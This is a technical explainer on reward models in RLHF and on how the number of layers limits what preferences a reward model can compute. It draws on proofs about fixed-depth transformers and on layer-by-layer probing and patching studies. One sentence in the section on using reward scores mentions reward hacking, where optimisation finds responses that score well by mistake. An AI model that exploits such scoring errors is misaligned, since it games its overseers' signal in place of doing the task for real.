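# How a reward model's depth limits the preferences it can represent

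## Reward models, their layers, and what shortening them means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. The reward should be higher for responses that people would like more. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. RLHF produces far more responses than people could rate, so people compare a limited number of them and the reward model learns to predict the comparisons. From then on, its scores are used in place of human judgment, so training cannot correct a fault that the scores do not reflect.

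Most reward models are large networks with many layers, and a model with fewer layers takes less compute to run. It is an open question whether removing layers makes a reward model slightly worse at judging everything, or first makes it worse at judging honesty, consistency across a long text, and harm that a reader would notice only by putting several facts together.

### From language model to reward model

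A reward model usually starts as a pretrained transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up what "it" refers to, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both parts as reading from and writing to a residual stream, which is the vector at each position, equal to the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. A vector halfway up the stack therefore has the same number of entries as one at the top, so a scoring device can be attached at any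 layer, though the score it gives there may not be good.

In a language model, a last matrix turns the top vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, replaced that matrix with a projection to a single number, and the recipe has changed little since. The stack of layers is the backbone and the new part is the reward head. The head is usually linear:

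r = w · h + b

Here h is the top-layer vector at the last token, w is a learned vector of the same length, and b is a constant. The last token is used because attention in these models looks only backwards, so no other position can draw on the whole text. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls h the preference representation. To affect the reward, information about a response must be in h, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

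Since the residual stream is a sum, the reward is one too. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, writes the reward as one term for the embedding, one for each attention part and each MLP, and the constant. The layers of a 32-layer model therefore contribute 64 terms. The total of the terms above a proposed cut may be a poor measure of what is lost by cutting there, because training fitted w to the full sum and a new head could weigh the remaining layers quite differently.

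### Training on comparisons

The training data are pairs: for one prompt, a response that the rater preferred and one that the rater rejected. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it by giving each item a positive strength p and setting the probability that a judge picks A over B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can take any value, and dividing through by the strength of A gives:

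P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result, because only the difference matters.

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.69, the loss is 0.37 when the rater chose A and 1.17 when the rater chose B. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability of the rater's choice, so it is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores nearly alike therefore affect training most, while pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. *The Hitchhiker's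 Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likens this to picking out hard examples.

This training usually changes the whole network. *CRISP* (2026), a project on reward models for cultural propriety, for example, added a randomly initialised linear head to each of two small Qwen3 language models and trained both the head and the backbone. Layer 10 of a reward model therefore differs somewhat from layer 10 of the language model it came from, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

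Reward models are usually judged by pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half correct. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a model that scores an honest answer barely above a dishonest one gets the same credit as a model that scores it far above.

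### What the score is for

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N. As *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the language model samples N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the response with the highest score becomes the output. This does not change the language model.

In reinforcement learning, the language model (the "policy") writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy. Wang and colleagues also rescale each score using the mean and spread of the scores for the same prompt, so here too only relative scores count. Both uses of the reward model search for high scores and will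 also find responses that score well by mistake, which is how reward hacking starts.

Some reward models are generative, meaning they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that they are roughly a hundred times slower than models that output a score directly. A generative model makes another pass through its layers for each token it writes, with its earlier reasoning available as input, so it can partly make up for having few layers by writing more. A model with a scalar head makes only one pass, so it has to do all its evaluation of a response within the layers it has.

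### Four things called shallow

Researchers can mean any of four arrangements by a "shallow" model or score, and depth is rarely the only thing that differs.

| Arrangement | Layers behind the score | Width | Parameters | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone truncation at layer k | k | same | fewer | new head, usually with further training of the layers kept |
| Probe on layer k of an intact model | k | same | all kept | the probe only |
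| Early exit | varies with the input | same | all kept | sometimes none, sometimes extra heads |
| Smaller model | all of its own | usually smaller | fewer | separate from the start, often with a different recipe |

Probing a frozen reward model at layer k gives the same output as truncating the model at k and attaching the same probe as its head, because the layers above k don't affect the vector at layer k. This equivalence no longer holds when developers retrain the layers they keep, because those layers can then adapt to the shorter model.

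*DiT-Reward* (2026) froze an image generator and trained probes on its individual layers to predict which of two images people prefer. Accuracy rose from 58.71% at layer 0 to 71.98% at layer 24, then fell in the last layers. The low accuracy at layer 0 shows that the probe could read little information about preferences there, in a network that had learned to make images rather than judge them. It does not show that a network with only a few layers could not learn the task. High accuracy does not show that the model uses the information a probe finds. Activation patching tests this by swapping an internal vector between two runs and checking whether the output changes.

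Layer pruning is similar to truncation, but it can remove layers from the middle of a model. Much else tends to change along with depth when a model is pruned. For example, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) discusses Minitron, a public model whose makers removed half the layers and then trained it on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The paper warns against comparing Minitron directly with the paper's own controlled experiments, which differ in the share and choice of layers removed, the data and the later training.

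Early exit keeps every layer in the model but can skip the later ones for a given input. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes a form in which the model makes a prediction after every layer and stops as soon as its confidence, the probability of its most likely answer, passes a threshold. Easy inputs use fewer layers than hard ones, so an average over all inputs mixes results from many depths. This scheme does not fit a reward model neatly, because a probability comes from the difference between two scores, not from a single score. If the exit reuses the final head, a poor score at layer k may mean only that the vector is not yet in the form that w was trained on.

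Smaller models are the most common comparison and the hardest to interpret, because they can also differ in width and training data, and some aren't shallower at all. In the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models both have 28 layers, but the smaller uses vectors of 1,536 numbers and the larger uses vectors of 3,584. The 72-billion model is both deeper (80 layers) and wider (8,192). The smallest, at 0.5 billion, has 24 layers, but it was trained on 12 trillion tokens of text and the others on 7 trillion. In the next generation, the 3-billion model has more layers (36) than the 7-billion model (28), according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

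*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on four Qwen3 backbones with the same preference data. The layer counts below come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and the scores are averages from one of the Skywork evaluations.

| Backbone | Layers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 76.2 |

The largest single gain, 3.3 points, is between two models of equal depth. The step that adds eight layers also more than doubles the number of parameters. Someone who saw only the models' names and scores could easily attribute all of the improvement to depth.

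None of these arrangements shortens the text, although papers also call that "truncation". *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) deletes the question or some of the solution steps from the input and measures how much the score changes, but every layer still runs. Every layer also runs when a score is read partway through a response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard loss uses only the output at the last token, so ordinary training gives a score at the tenth token of a longer response no particular meaning. Some developers also train reward models on shortened responses, which changes the data but removes no layers.

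### Three senses of "cannot represent"

The claim that a reward model cannot represent a preference may mean that no setting of its weights computes that preference. Layers run one after another, so their number constrains how many steps of computation a model can carry out, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes. No amount of training will let a model make a judgment that needs more successive steps than it can carry out. Some limits do not depend on depth. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of a single number to each option can agree with all three preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the limitations of Bradley-Terry models, along with the fact that they reduce every quality to one number.

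It may also mean that the layers compute the relevant facts but the head can't combine them correctly. Suppose the final vector has one coordinate for "the answer is correct" and another for "the answer sounds confident". A rater who values calibration prefers confidence when the answer is correct and hedging when it is wrong. A linear head would need a positive weight on confidence for correct answers and a negative weight for wrong ones, but it applies the same weight to every answer. Another nonlinear step that combines the two coordinates would solve the problem, and it could sit in the head or in another layer of the backbone. Cutting layers could therefore remove a preference by removing this step, even if the remaining layers still compute both facts.

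Some evidence suggests that the readout matters in practice. *BaseReward* (2025) tested reward models for text and images and found that a one-layer linear head performed worst and a two-layer head performed best. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) ran a narrow reward channel through all the layers of a language model. The channel added 35.7 million parameters and predicted token-by-token rewards better than a four-layer head on top with 50.3 million. Razin and colleagues compared the usual linear head with a reward computed from the probabilities that the language model assigns to the response's tokens. With the same data, loss and starting model, the token-probability version relied more on particular wordings and performed worse on paraphrased or translated responses. Training also changed the backbones in that experiment, so the readout affected what the layers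 learned as well as what it extracted from them.

A reward model may also lack a preference because its training data never taught it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A model that learns from such labels will do the same at any depth. Even when labels are accurate, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) observes, they record which response won but not which quality decided it. If the honest responses in a dataset are also the longer ones, a preference for length fits the labels as well as a preference for honesty does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the choice of reward function as "underdetermined" outside the range of the data.

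Different evidence bears on each sense. Proofs about fixed-depth transformers show what these models cannot compute with any choice of weights. If a probe succeeds where the model's own score fails, that suggests a problem with the head, or with labels that did not train the head to use the information. Errors that persist in full-depth models suggest a problem with the data. If a truncated model does badly after retraining, the cause is harder to identify, because suitable weights may exist that training failed to find.

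### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that lower layers represent surface features such as length, format and wording, while higher layers form judgments that combine many facts. If so, truncation should remove those judgments first.

Several studies have found that early and late layers do different things. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed BERT, an early transformer, and found parts of speech in the lowest layers, followed by sentence structure, names, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. They also found that the model often revised its low-level decisions based on higher-level ones, so this order holds only in aggregate. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the early layers of language models mostly predict common tokens, which later layers replace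 with ones that fit the context. In reward models, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found the neurons specific to one objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, mainly in the late layers.

Other results count against the hypothesis. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that early layers combine features and later layers make minor refinements, on tasks from everyday sentence completion to competition mathematics. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* likewise concludes that current models underuse the second half of their layers. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier work in which information about meaning was not always strongest at the final layer. Surface features may well come first, but the hypothesis could still fail in practice if the model finishes combining features by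 the middle of the stack and the cut removes only layers above that point.

The hypothesis predicts that truncation will reduce accuracy more on pairs where the preference depends on honesty, consistency or subtle harm than on pairs where it depends on length or fluency, so a general drop in accuracy would not show whether the hypothesis is true. An uneven drop could also occur because the full model separates the subtle pairs by only a small margin. Any damage to the model would then reverse those rankings first, whether or not the missing layers had anything to do with honesty. A convincing test would compare subtle and obvious pairs that the full-depth model separates by similar margins.

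## What a fixed number of layers can compute in theory

The number of layers in a reward model limits how many successive steps it can carry out, and theorists have worked out what this limit excludes for several precisely defined tasks. Some of these tasks need more layers as they grow, but far fewer than their number of steps suggests. The proofs rule out very little for an eight-layer model on text of ordinary length.

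### Why depth means steps in sequence

At each layer, all positions compute their new vectors at the same time, using only vectors from the layer below. Any step that needs another position's result from the same layer must therefore happen in a later layer. A longer text adds positions, which allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

Suppose an assistant explains a loan in nine numbered steps. Step 2 defines the base as the loan without fees. Step 4 sets the opening balance equal to the base, step 6 sets the principal equal to the opening balance, and step 7 sets the taxable sum equal to the principal. In step 9 the assistant claims that the taxable sum includes fees. To notice that this contradicts step 2, a reader must follow four links, from step 9 to 7, 6, 4 and 2.

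Following one link per layer would take four layers, but a method called pointer doubling is faster. Each step starts with a pointer to the step it refers to, and in every round it replaces that pointer with the pointer held by the step it points to. Step 2 refers to nothing earlier, so it points to itself.

| Step | Pointer at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
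| 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A pointer spans one link at the start, and its span doubles each round. After r rounds it spans 2^r links, so eight ideal rounds cover 256 links. One more layer can then compare step 9 with the definition. Few real answers contain close to 256 linked references, so theory alone does not show that a reward model cut to eight layers would fail on realistic text. But a trained network may use its depth far less efficiently. It has to use some layers to work out that "the taxable sum" refers to step 7, and training is not guaranteed to produce the doubling method.

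### The k-hop result

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that transformers can carry out pointer doubling. Their task, k-hop induction heads, starts at the last token of a string and makes k hops. Each hop goes back to the previous occurrence of the current token, then moves to the token after it. In "baebcabebdea", the first hop goes from the final "a" back to the previous "a", then to the "b" after it. The second hop goes from that "b" back to the previous "b", then to the "c" after it.

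A transformer that attends only backwards can solve the task for any k with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, so eight layers are enough for every k up to 127. It needs only one attention head per layer, and its vectors can stay the same length as the text grows. The proof assumes numbers with roughly log N bits for a text of N tokens. It also allows the MLPs to compute any function of the vector at one position, which real MLPs of moderate size can't do.

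There is also a matching lower bound, which requires depth to grow at least in proportion to log k. It applies when k grows as a power of the text length (up to the square root) while the number of heads times the vector length grows more slowly than k. It also depends on the conjecture that networked computers, each holding a small part of a graph, need about log N rounds of messages to distinguish one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes. Sanford and colleagues showed that these computers can simulate a transformer using a few rounds per layer, so a transformer that worked with much less depth would contradict the conjecture.

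In experiments on strings of 100 tokens, small trained models with four layers handled k up to 4, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six layers up to 16. Their attention patterns closely matched the intermediate pointers of the doubling method. Training can therefore find this method when the task is clean and the model has little else to learn.

### TC0, and why it cannot separate 8 layers from 80

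The most general limit on transformers comes from the theory of Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The gates can take any number of inputs and test whether at least a given number of them are 1, so these circuits can count.

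In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, assuming that its numbers have on the order of log n bits for n tokens and that its MLPs need little memory to compute. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone uses in practice. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that if the number of bits stays constant as the text grows, the limit tightens to AC0, a class of circuits that have no counting gates and can't decide whether most of their inputs are 1.

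These theorems apply to reward models almost directly. In the survey's definition, a transformer that accepts or rejects a text has the same linear head as a reward model, followed by a cutoff. Comparing two responses takes two passes and a subtraction, which leaves the depth fixed. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove that any constant number of passes amounts to a fixed-depth circuit, so the limit also applies to the average score of five reward models.

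Under widely believed conjectures, several natural problems lie outside TC0, including deciding whether a path joins two points in a graph, solving systems of linear equations, and tracking certain kinds of changing state through a long series of updates. The conjectures are necessary because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has proved that TC0 differs from P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

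However, TC0 is too coarse a class for studying truncation. An 8-layer model and an 80-layer model both have a fixed number of layers, so both fall within it, and the theorem can't show that cutting the larger model from 80 layers to 8 loses anything. The theorem also concerns exact solutions on inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that transformers may easily solve the excluded problems when inputs are short.

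### Results for particular depths

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first lower bound for transformers of several layers that rests on no conjecture. Their task is a series of L table lookups. Each lookup uses the previous result together with one more input, and these extra inputs all come at the end of the text, after the tables. An L-layer transformer that attends only backwards can't solve the task if

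H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of heads, d the length of each head's vectors, p the number of bits per entry and n the length of the text. With L + 1 layers, a very small model can solve it.

Pointer doubling doesn't help here because each lookup depends on an input that appears only at the end, so earlier positions can't combine two tables in advance without covering every value that input might take. About log L layers are enough if attention can run in both directions. Most reward models attend only backwards, so a closing claim that determines which earlier definitions matter could require more depth than the same claim placed first.

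At eight layers, the formula doesn't exclude any model that a developer might build. The exponent is then 2^−32, so even if H · d · p were only 2, the text would need more than 2^(4 billion) tokens before the theorem applied. The result does show that one layer can make a very large difference on some task.

Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can recognise any regular language on n tokens. Regular languages are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check from left to right, such as a series of transfers that returns a document to its first owner. About 2 log₂ n + 18 layers can decide whether a path joins two points in a graph of n points, given n³ blank tokens as workspace and some heads that can attend to both earlier and later tokens. Both constructions assume that attention spreads evenly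 over the highest-scoring positions.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied a model that searches a graph and writes down each point it visits, going back when it reaches a dead end. With L ≥ 3 layers, the model can look 1 + 2^(L−3) links ahead before each choice. Early layers collect each point's neighbours, and every further layer doubles the distance covered. A computer has checked the proofs.

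| Task | Reach proved for L layers | 8 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-hop (Sanford and colleagues) | all k below 2^(L−1) | 127 hops | about 2.1 billion hops |
| Looking ahead in a graph (Ma and Sojoudi) | 1 + 2^(L−3) links | 33 links | about 537 million links |
| Regular languages (Merrill and Sabharwal) | 2^((L−9)/4) + 1 tokens | 1 token | 54 tokens |
| Graph connectivity (Merrill and Sabharwal) | 2^((L−20)/2) points | none | 64 points |

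Suitable weights are guaranteed to exist for each of these figures, but a model might do better with a cleverer construction. The figures in the bottom rows are low partly because the constructions use some layers for bookkeeping.

Trained models do much better than the guarantee for regular languages. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements. There are 60 possible orders in this version of the task, and the sequence of moves matters, so counting the moves is not enough. The longest sequence on which a model stayed at least 95% accurate fitted the formula

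L = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

By this formula, 24 layers can track about 313 moves and 12 layers about 55, so halving the depth reduces the number of moves by more than four fifths. These were separate models trained at each depth, and removing half the layers from a trained model could do more damage.

The formula gives about 31 moves for eight layers. On the same task, He and colleagues found that their eight-layer models tracked about 110 moves, their four-layer models about 30 and their two-layer models about 8. The two teams trained their models and measured success differently, so neither 31 nor 110 is a fixed limit for eight layers. In both studies, the number of moves a model could track grew much faster than its depth.

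### What width can replace

Backbone truncation removes layers but leaves the vector length unchanged. Width can make up for the lost depth when the work can be done in parallel, because longer vectors and more heads let a layer carry more facts and make more comparisons at once. Ma and Sojoudi quantify this tradeoff for searching a densely connected graph of N points. A single layer that picks the next point to visit needs heads × vector length × precision to grow as N². With two layers, N log N is enough for the whole search.

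Width is a poor substitute for depth on long chains of dependent steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a model of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the text. In their experiments at six layers, doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 raised the number of moves a model could track from about 23 to about 30, according to their fitted formula. Adding roughly five layers doubled the number of moves. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) similarly concludes that, for models with blank tokens added to the input, more width does not enlarge the class of problems a fixed-depth model can solve once there is enough room to store intermediate values.

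*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that blank tokens let a fixed-depth model compute more, up to all of TC0, because they provide extra positions for parallel work. A truncated reward model that is still wide may therefore check fifty separate claims against fifty known facts, yet fail on one claim that depends on a long chain of steps.

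### Written steps add serial computation

A model can escape the limit on successive steps by writing out its reasoning. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a fixed-depth transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t intermediate tokens. If the number of written tokens grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can recognise every regular language. If it grows polynomially, the model can solve exactly the problems in P. The constructions assume attention that spreads evenly over the highest-scoring positions, a mask that stops a position attending to itself, and slightly generalised layer normalisation.

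*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. A few steps add little, since Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model with a number of steps proportional to log n stays within TC0. The content of the steps also matters. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps of their small models with filler, accuracy on the rearrangement task fell from 100% to chance, about 1 in 60.

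Generative reward models can use this theorem, though how much they gain in practice has to be measured. A scalar reward model writes nothing, but the response it reads may already contain the steps. He and colleagues point out that a one-pass grader can check a long solution if each step follows from a few earlier ones by a short computation. It checks all the steps in parallel and then tests whether every check passed. In the loan example, an assistant that wrote "the taxable sum, which is the loan without fees, includes fees" would state the whole contradiction in one sentence.

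If a response skips steps that take serial work to reconstruct, the grader has to redo that work within its own layers. He and colleagues add that when a response gives only a conclusion, a shallow grader that could verify it could also be used to solve the problem at shallow depth. That holds when there are few possible answers, since the grader could test them all in parallel, but it does not hold in general. For example, multiplying two primes to check a factorisation is easy, while finding them is believed to be hard. Other things equal, a truncated reward model should have more trouble with terse answers than with fully worked ones.

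### A limit that depth cannot remove

A scalar reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences at any depth, and these preferences can arise even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which is impossible because the first two inequalities imply r(A) > r(C).

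Suppose two-thirds majorities prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each majority corresponds to a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to about 2.08, but r(A) − r(B) + r(B) − r(C) + r(C) − r(A) is always zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair. Any strict ranking gets at most two of the three pairs right. More layers can change how the model computes the three scores, but the differences will still add up to zero.

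A reward model can represent a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, if it outputs a vector for each response instead of a single score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) takes this approach and computes the preference between two responses from both vectors. In the simplest case, A, B and C sit at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle, and the score for one response over another is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. The score is 0.87 for each preference in the cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines such a term with an ordinary scalar reward. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, this improved results on the reward-model test RewardBench 2 by 1.23%.

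It is unclear how much cycles matter in practice. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) reports that studies of human choice have found them, but that researchers disagree about how common they are. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) adds that a single reward may also misrepresent raters who have different preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* treats cycles largely as inconsistent labels, which it corrects or gives less weight. A consistent preference for honest over dishonest answers forms no cycle, so this limit probably has little bearing on whether truncation harms judgments of honesty.

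### From worst cases to learned preferences

A problem can be beyond fixed-depth models because of a few very hard inputs, even if a shallow model answers nearly all the others correctly. He and colleagues therefore distinguish problems that shallow circuits get wrong on at least one input from problems they get wrong on a fixed share of typical inputs. Only the second kind of failure would clearly lower a reward model's pairwise accuracy. The proofs cover artificial tasks such as the rearrangement problem, and none shows that judging honesty or subtle harm is a problem of the second kind.

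Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. He and colleagues also tested a version of their task that a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly at any length. Their trained models were right only a quarter of the time on sequences of 128 moves when they did not write out steps.

Large pretrained models may not use their depth to reason through more steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that models did not handle the later steps of a multi-step problem in later layers, which they would do if each layer built on the previous layer's result. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* found that models use about the same share of their depth on easy and hard tasks. If reward models inherit this pattern, removing their upper layers may not impair their multi-step reasoning.

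Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting worst-case results with the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge. For preferences, this would require knowing how many successive steps real comparisons take, which none of these works measures. Detecting the loan contradiction takes two rounds of doubling and a comparison. If an eight-layer reward model missed it, the more likely explanations would be its training or the number of layers it had already used to process the words.

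## Layer-by-layer studies of reward models and AI judges

The proofs about depth do not show where trained reward models form their preferences. Researchers have studied this by tracking the reward across layers, training probes on intermediate layers, and altering one layer's output to see whether the score changes. The results of these methods often conflict, and none of the methods reduces the model's depth. Some of the largest studies concern AI judges, which are language models that compare or grade answers by writing a verdict. A judge ends in a vocabulary matrix instead of a reward head, but both kinds of model have to evaluate the response in the layers below.

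### The reward lens

The reward head's weight vector w can multiply the vectors at lower layers as well as the one at the top. Nadaf calls this the reward lens, after the logit lens, which applies a language model's vocabulary matrix to its earlier layers. For a pair of responses it works as follows:

1. Run the reward model on the preferred response and on the rejected one, and store the last token's vector after every layer.
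2. Multiply each stored vector by w, which gives one provisional score per layer for each response.
3. At each layer, subtract the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score.
4. Find the first layer at which this gap has the same sign as the final gap and at least half its size.

Suppose the final gap in a 32-layer model is 6, and the lens shows gaps of 0.5 after layer 16, 2.7 after layer 28 and 3.2 after layer 29. The gap passes 3, half its final value, at layer 29, so the preference forms there, at about 0.91 of the model's depth.

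Nadaf applied the lens to Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, two 32-layer reward models built on Llama. Skywork-Reward has one linear head, while ArmoRM scores 19 qualities and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf used 200 response pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity, all from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models.

| Dimension | Skywork: depth (spread) | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth (spread) | ArmoRM: final gap |
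|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 (0.13) | 6.4 | 0.73 (0.26) | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 (0.11) | 9.4 | 0.78 (0.22) | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 (0.11) | 4.5 | 0.64 (0.34) | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 (0.06) | 5.2 | 0.68 (0.24) | 0.05 |

The depths are means over pairs, and the spreads are standard deviations. Each model has its own reward scale, so the gaps are comparable only within a column.

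Results from Skywork and ArmoRM don't fit the simple version of the hypothesis that surface features come first and judgments of content later, which predicts that verbosity forms early and correctness late. In Skywork, verbosity forms last, although the four means differ by only about one layer. In ArmoRM, correctness forms first, at around layer 20.

The ArmoRM figures are less reliable than the Skywork ones. ArmoRM has no single w, so the lens used the average of its 19 weight vectors and ignored the weights that depend on the prompt. The lens therefore did not track ArmoRM's actual score. Correctness also has the smallest final gap and the widest spread. When the final gap is tiny, a chance fluctuation in a middle layer can easily reach half of it, making the preference appear to form earlier than it does.

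### Why a late reading does not mean late information

Training fits w to the top layer only. A lower layer may represent the same preference in a direction that w ignores, in which case the lens will not show it.

Suppose that at layer 16 the vectors for two responses differ by 3 in their first coordinate and are equal in their second, and that w is (0, 1). The lens then shows a gap of zero. If layer 28 copies the first coordinate into the second, the lens shows a gap of 3 from that layer on and places the preference at 0.88 of depth. But a new head with weights (1, 0) would separate the two responses equally well at layer 16, so the model could be cut there without loss if it were given that head.

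In many transformers the vectors also grow longer with depth, which would delay the halfway point even if the ranking had settled much earlier. This doesn't seem to be the main reason for Skywork's late readings, because Nadaf reports that the depths hardly depend on whether the final normalisation, which rescales the vectors, is applied at every layer or only at the end.

The halfway criterion is also stricter than truncation requires. A gap with the right sign ranks the pair correctly even at a tenth of its final size, but it is too small to meet the criterion for a formed preference. The share of pairs with the right sign at each layer would be more useful for deciding where to truncate a model, preferably measured with a head fitted to that layer.

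### Attribution and patching disagree

Attribution splits the difference between two responses' scores into the amounts contributed by each attention part and each MLP. By this measure, the last layers matter most. In both models, the final MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs on each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. Skywork's top ten contributors were also much the same across all four dimensions, with an overlap of at least 0.82 between any two sets (1 means identical), compared with 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. If attribution were a good guide to which parts are necessary, cutting Skywork's last layers should damage all four kinds of preference together.

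Nadaf checked attribution against activation patching, which replaced one part's output on the preferred response with the same part's output on the rejected response, ran the rest of the model, and measured the change in reward. On one helpfulness pair, the largest contributions to Skywork's reward gap under attribution came from the last three MLPs, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward units. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention part (6.09). On a correctness pair, attention parts in the middle layers had the largest patching effects.

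Across all 64 parts, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so attribution did not predict which parts changed the score. Each average is based on three pairs, one per dimension.

Giving the early layers vectors from a different text probably scrambles the input, since these layers process individual words and every later layer builds on the result. The large effects there probably do not mean that preferences form in the early layers. Exchanging a good response for a bad one should change the reward by roughly the average gap between helpful and unhelpful responses, but the first MLP's effect is almost five times that gap.

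The late MLPs had effects near zero. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other paths compensate when one part changes. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the head come after it. The cause may be that the test copies outputs position by position and stops when the shorter text ends. If the preferred response is longer, the swap never reaches its last token. The head uses only that token, so a swap in the last layer cannot affect the score.

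In a much larger study, *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) also found that attribution is a poor guide to causal effect, though the mismatch was less extreme. They ran interventions on 41 judges and found a rank correlation of 0.31 between the two measures. For scalar reward models, it was 0.32. Attribution peaked at layer 30 and causal effect at layer 18. The main reason for the mismatch was that attribution does not count indirect effects, in which a part changes the verdict by changing what later parts do. Indirect effects made up 82% of the effect they traced.

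Even good patching results would be weak evidence of how truncation affects a model, because patching changes one part and leaves the rest in place, while truncation removes everything above the cut and usually adds a new head.

### Probes trained on intermediate layers

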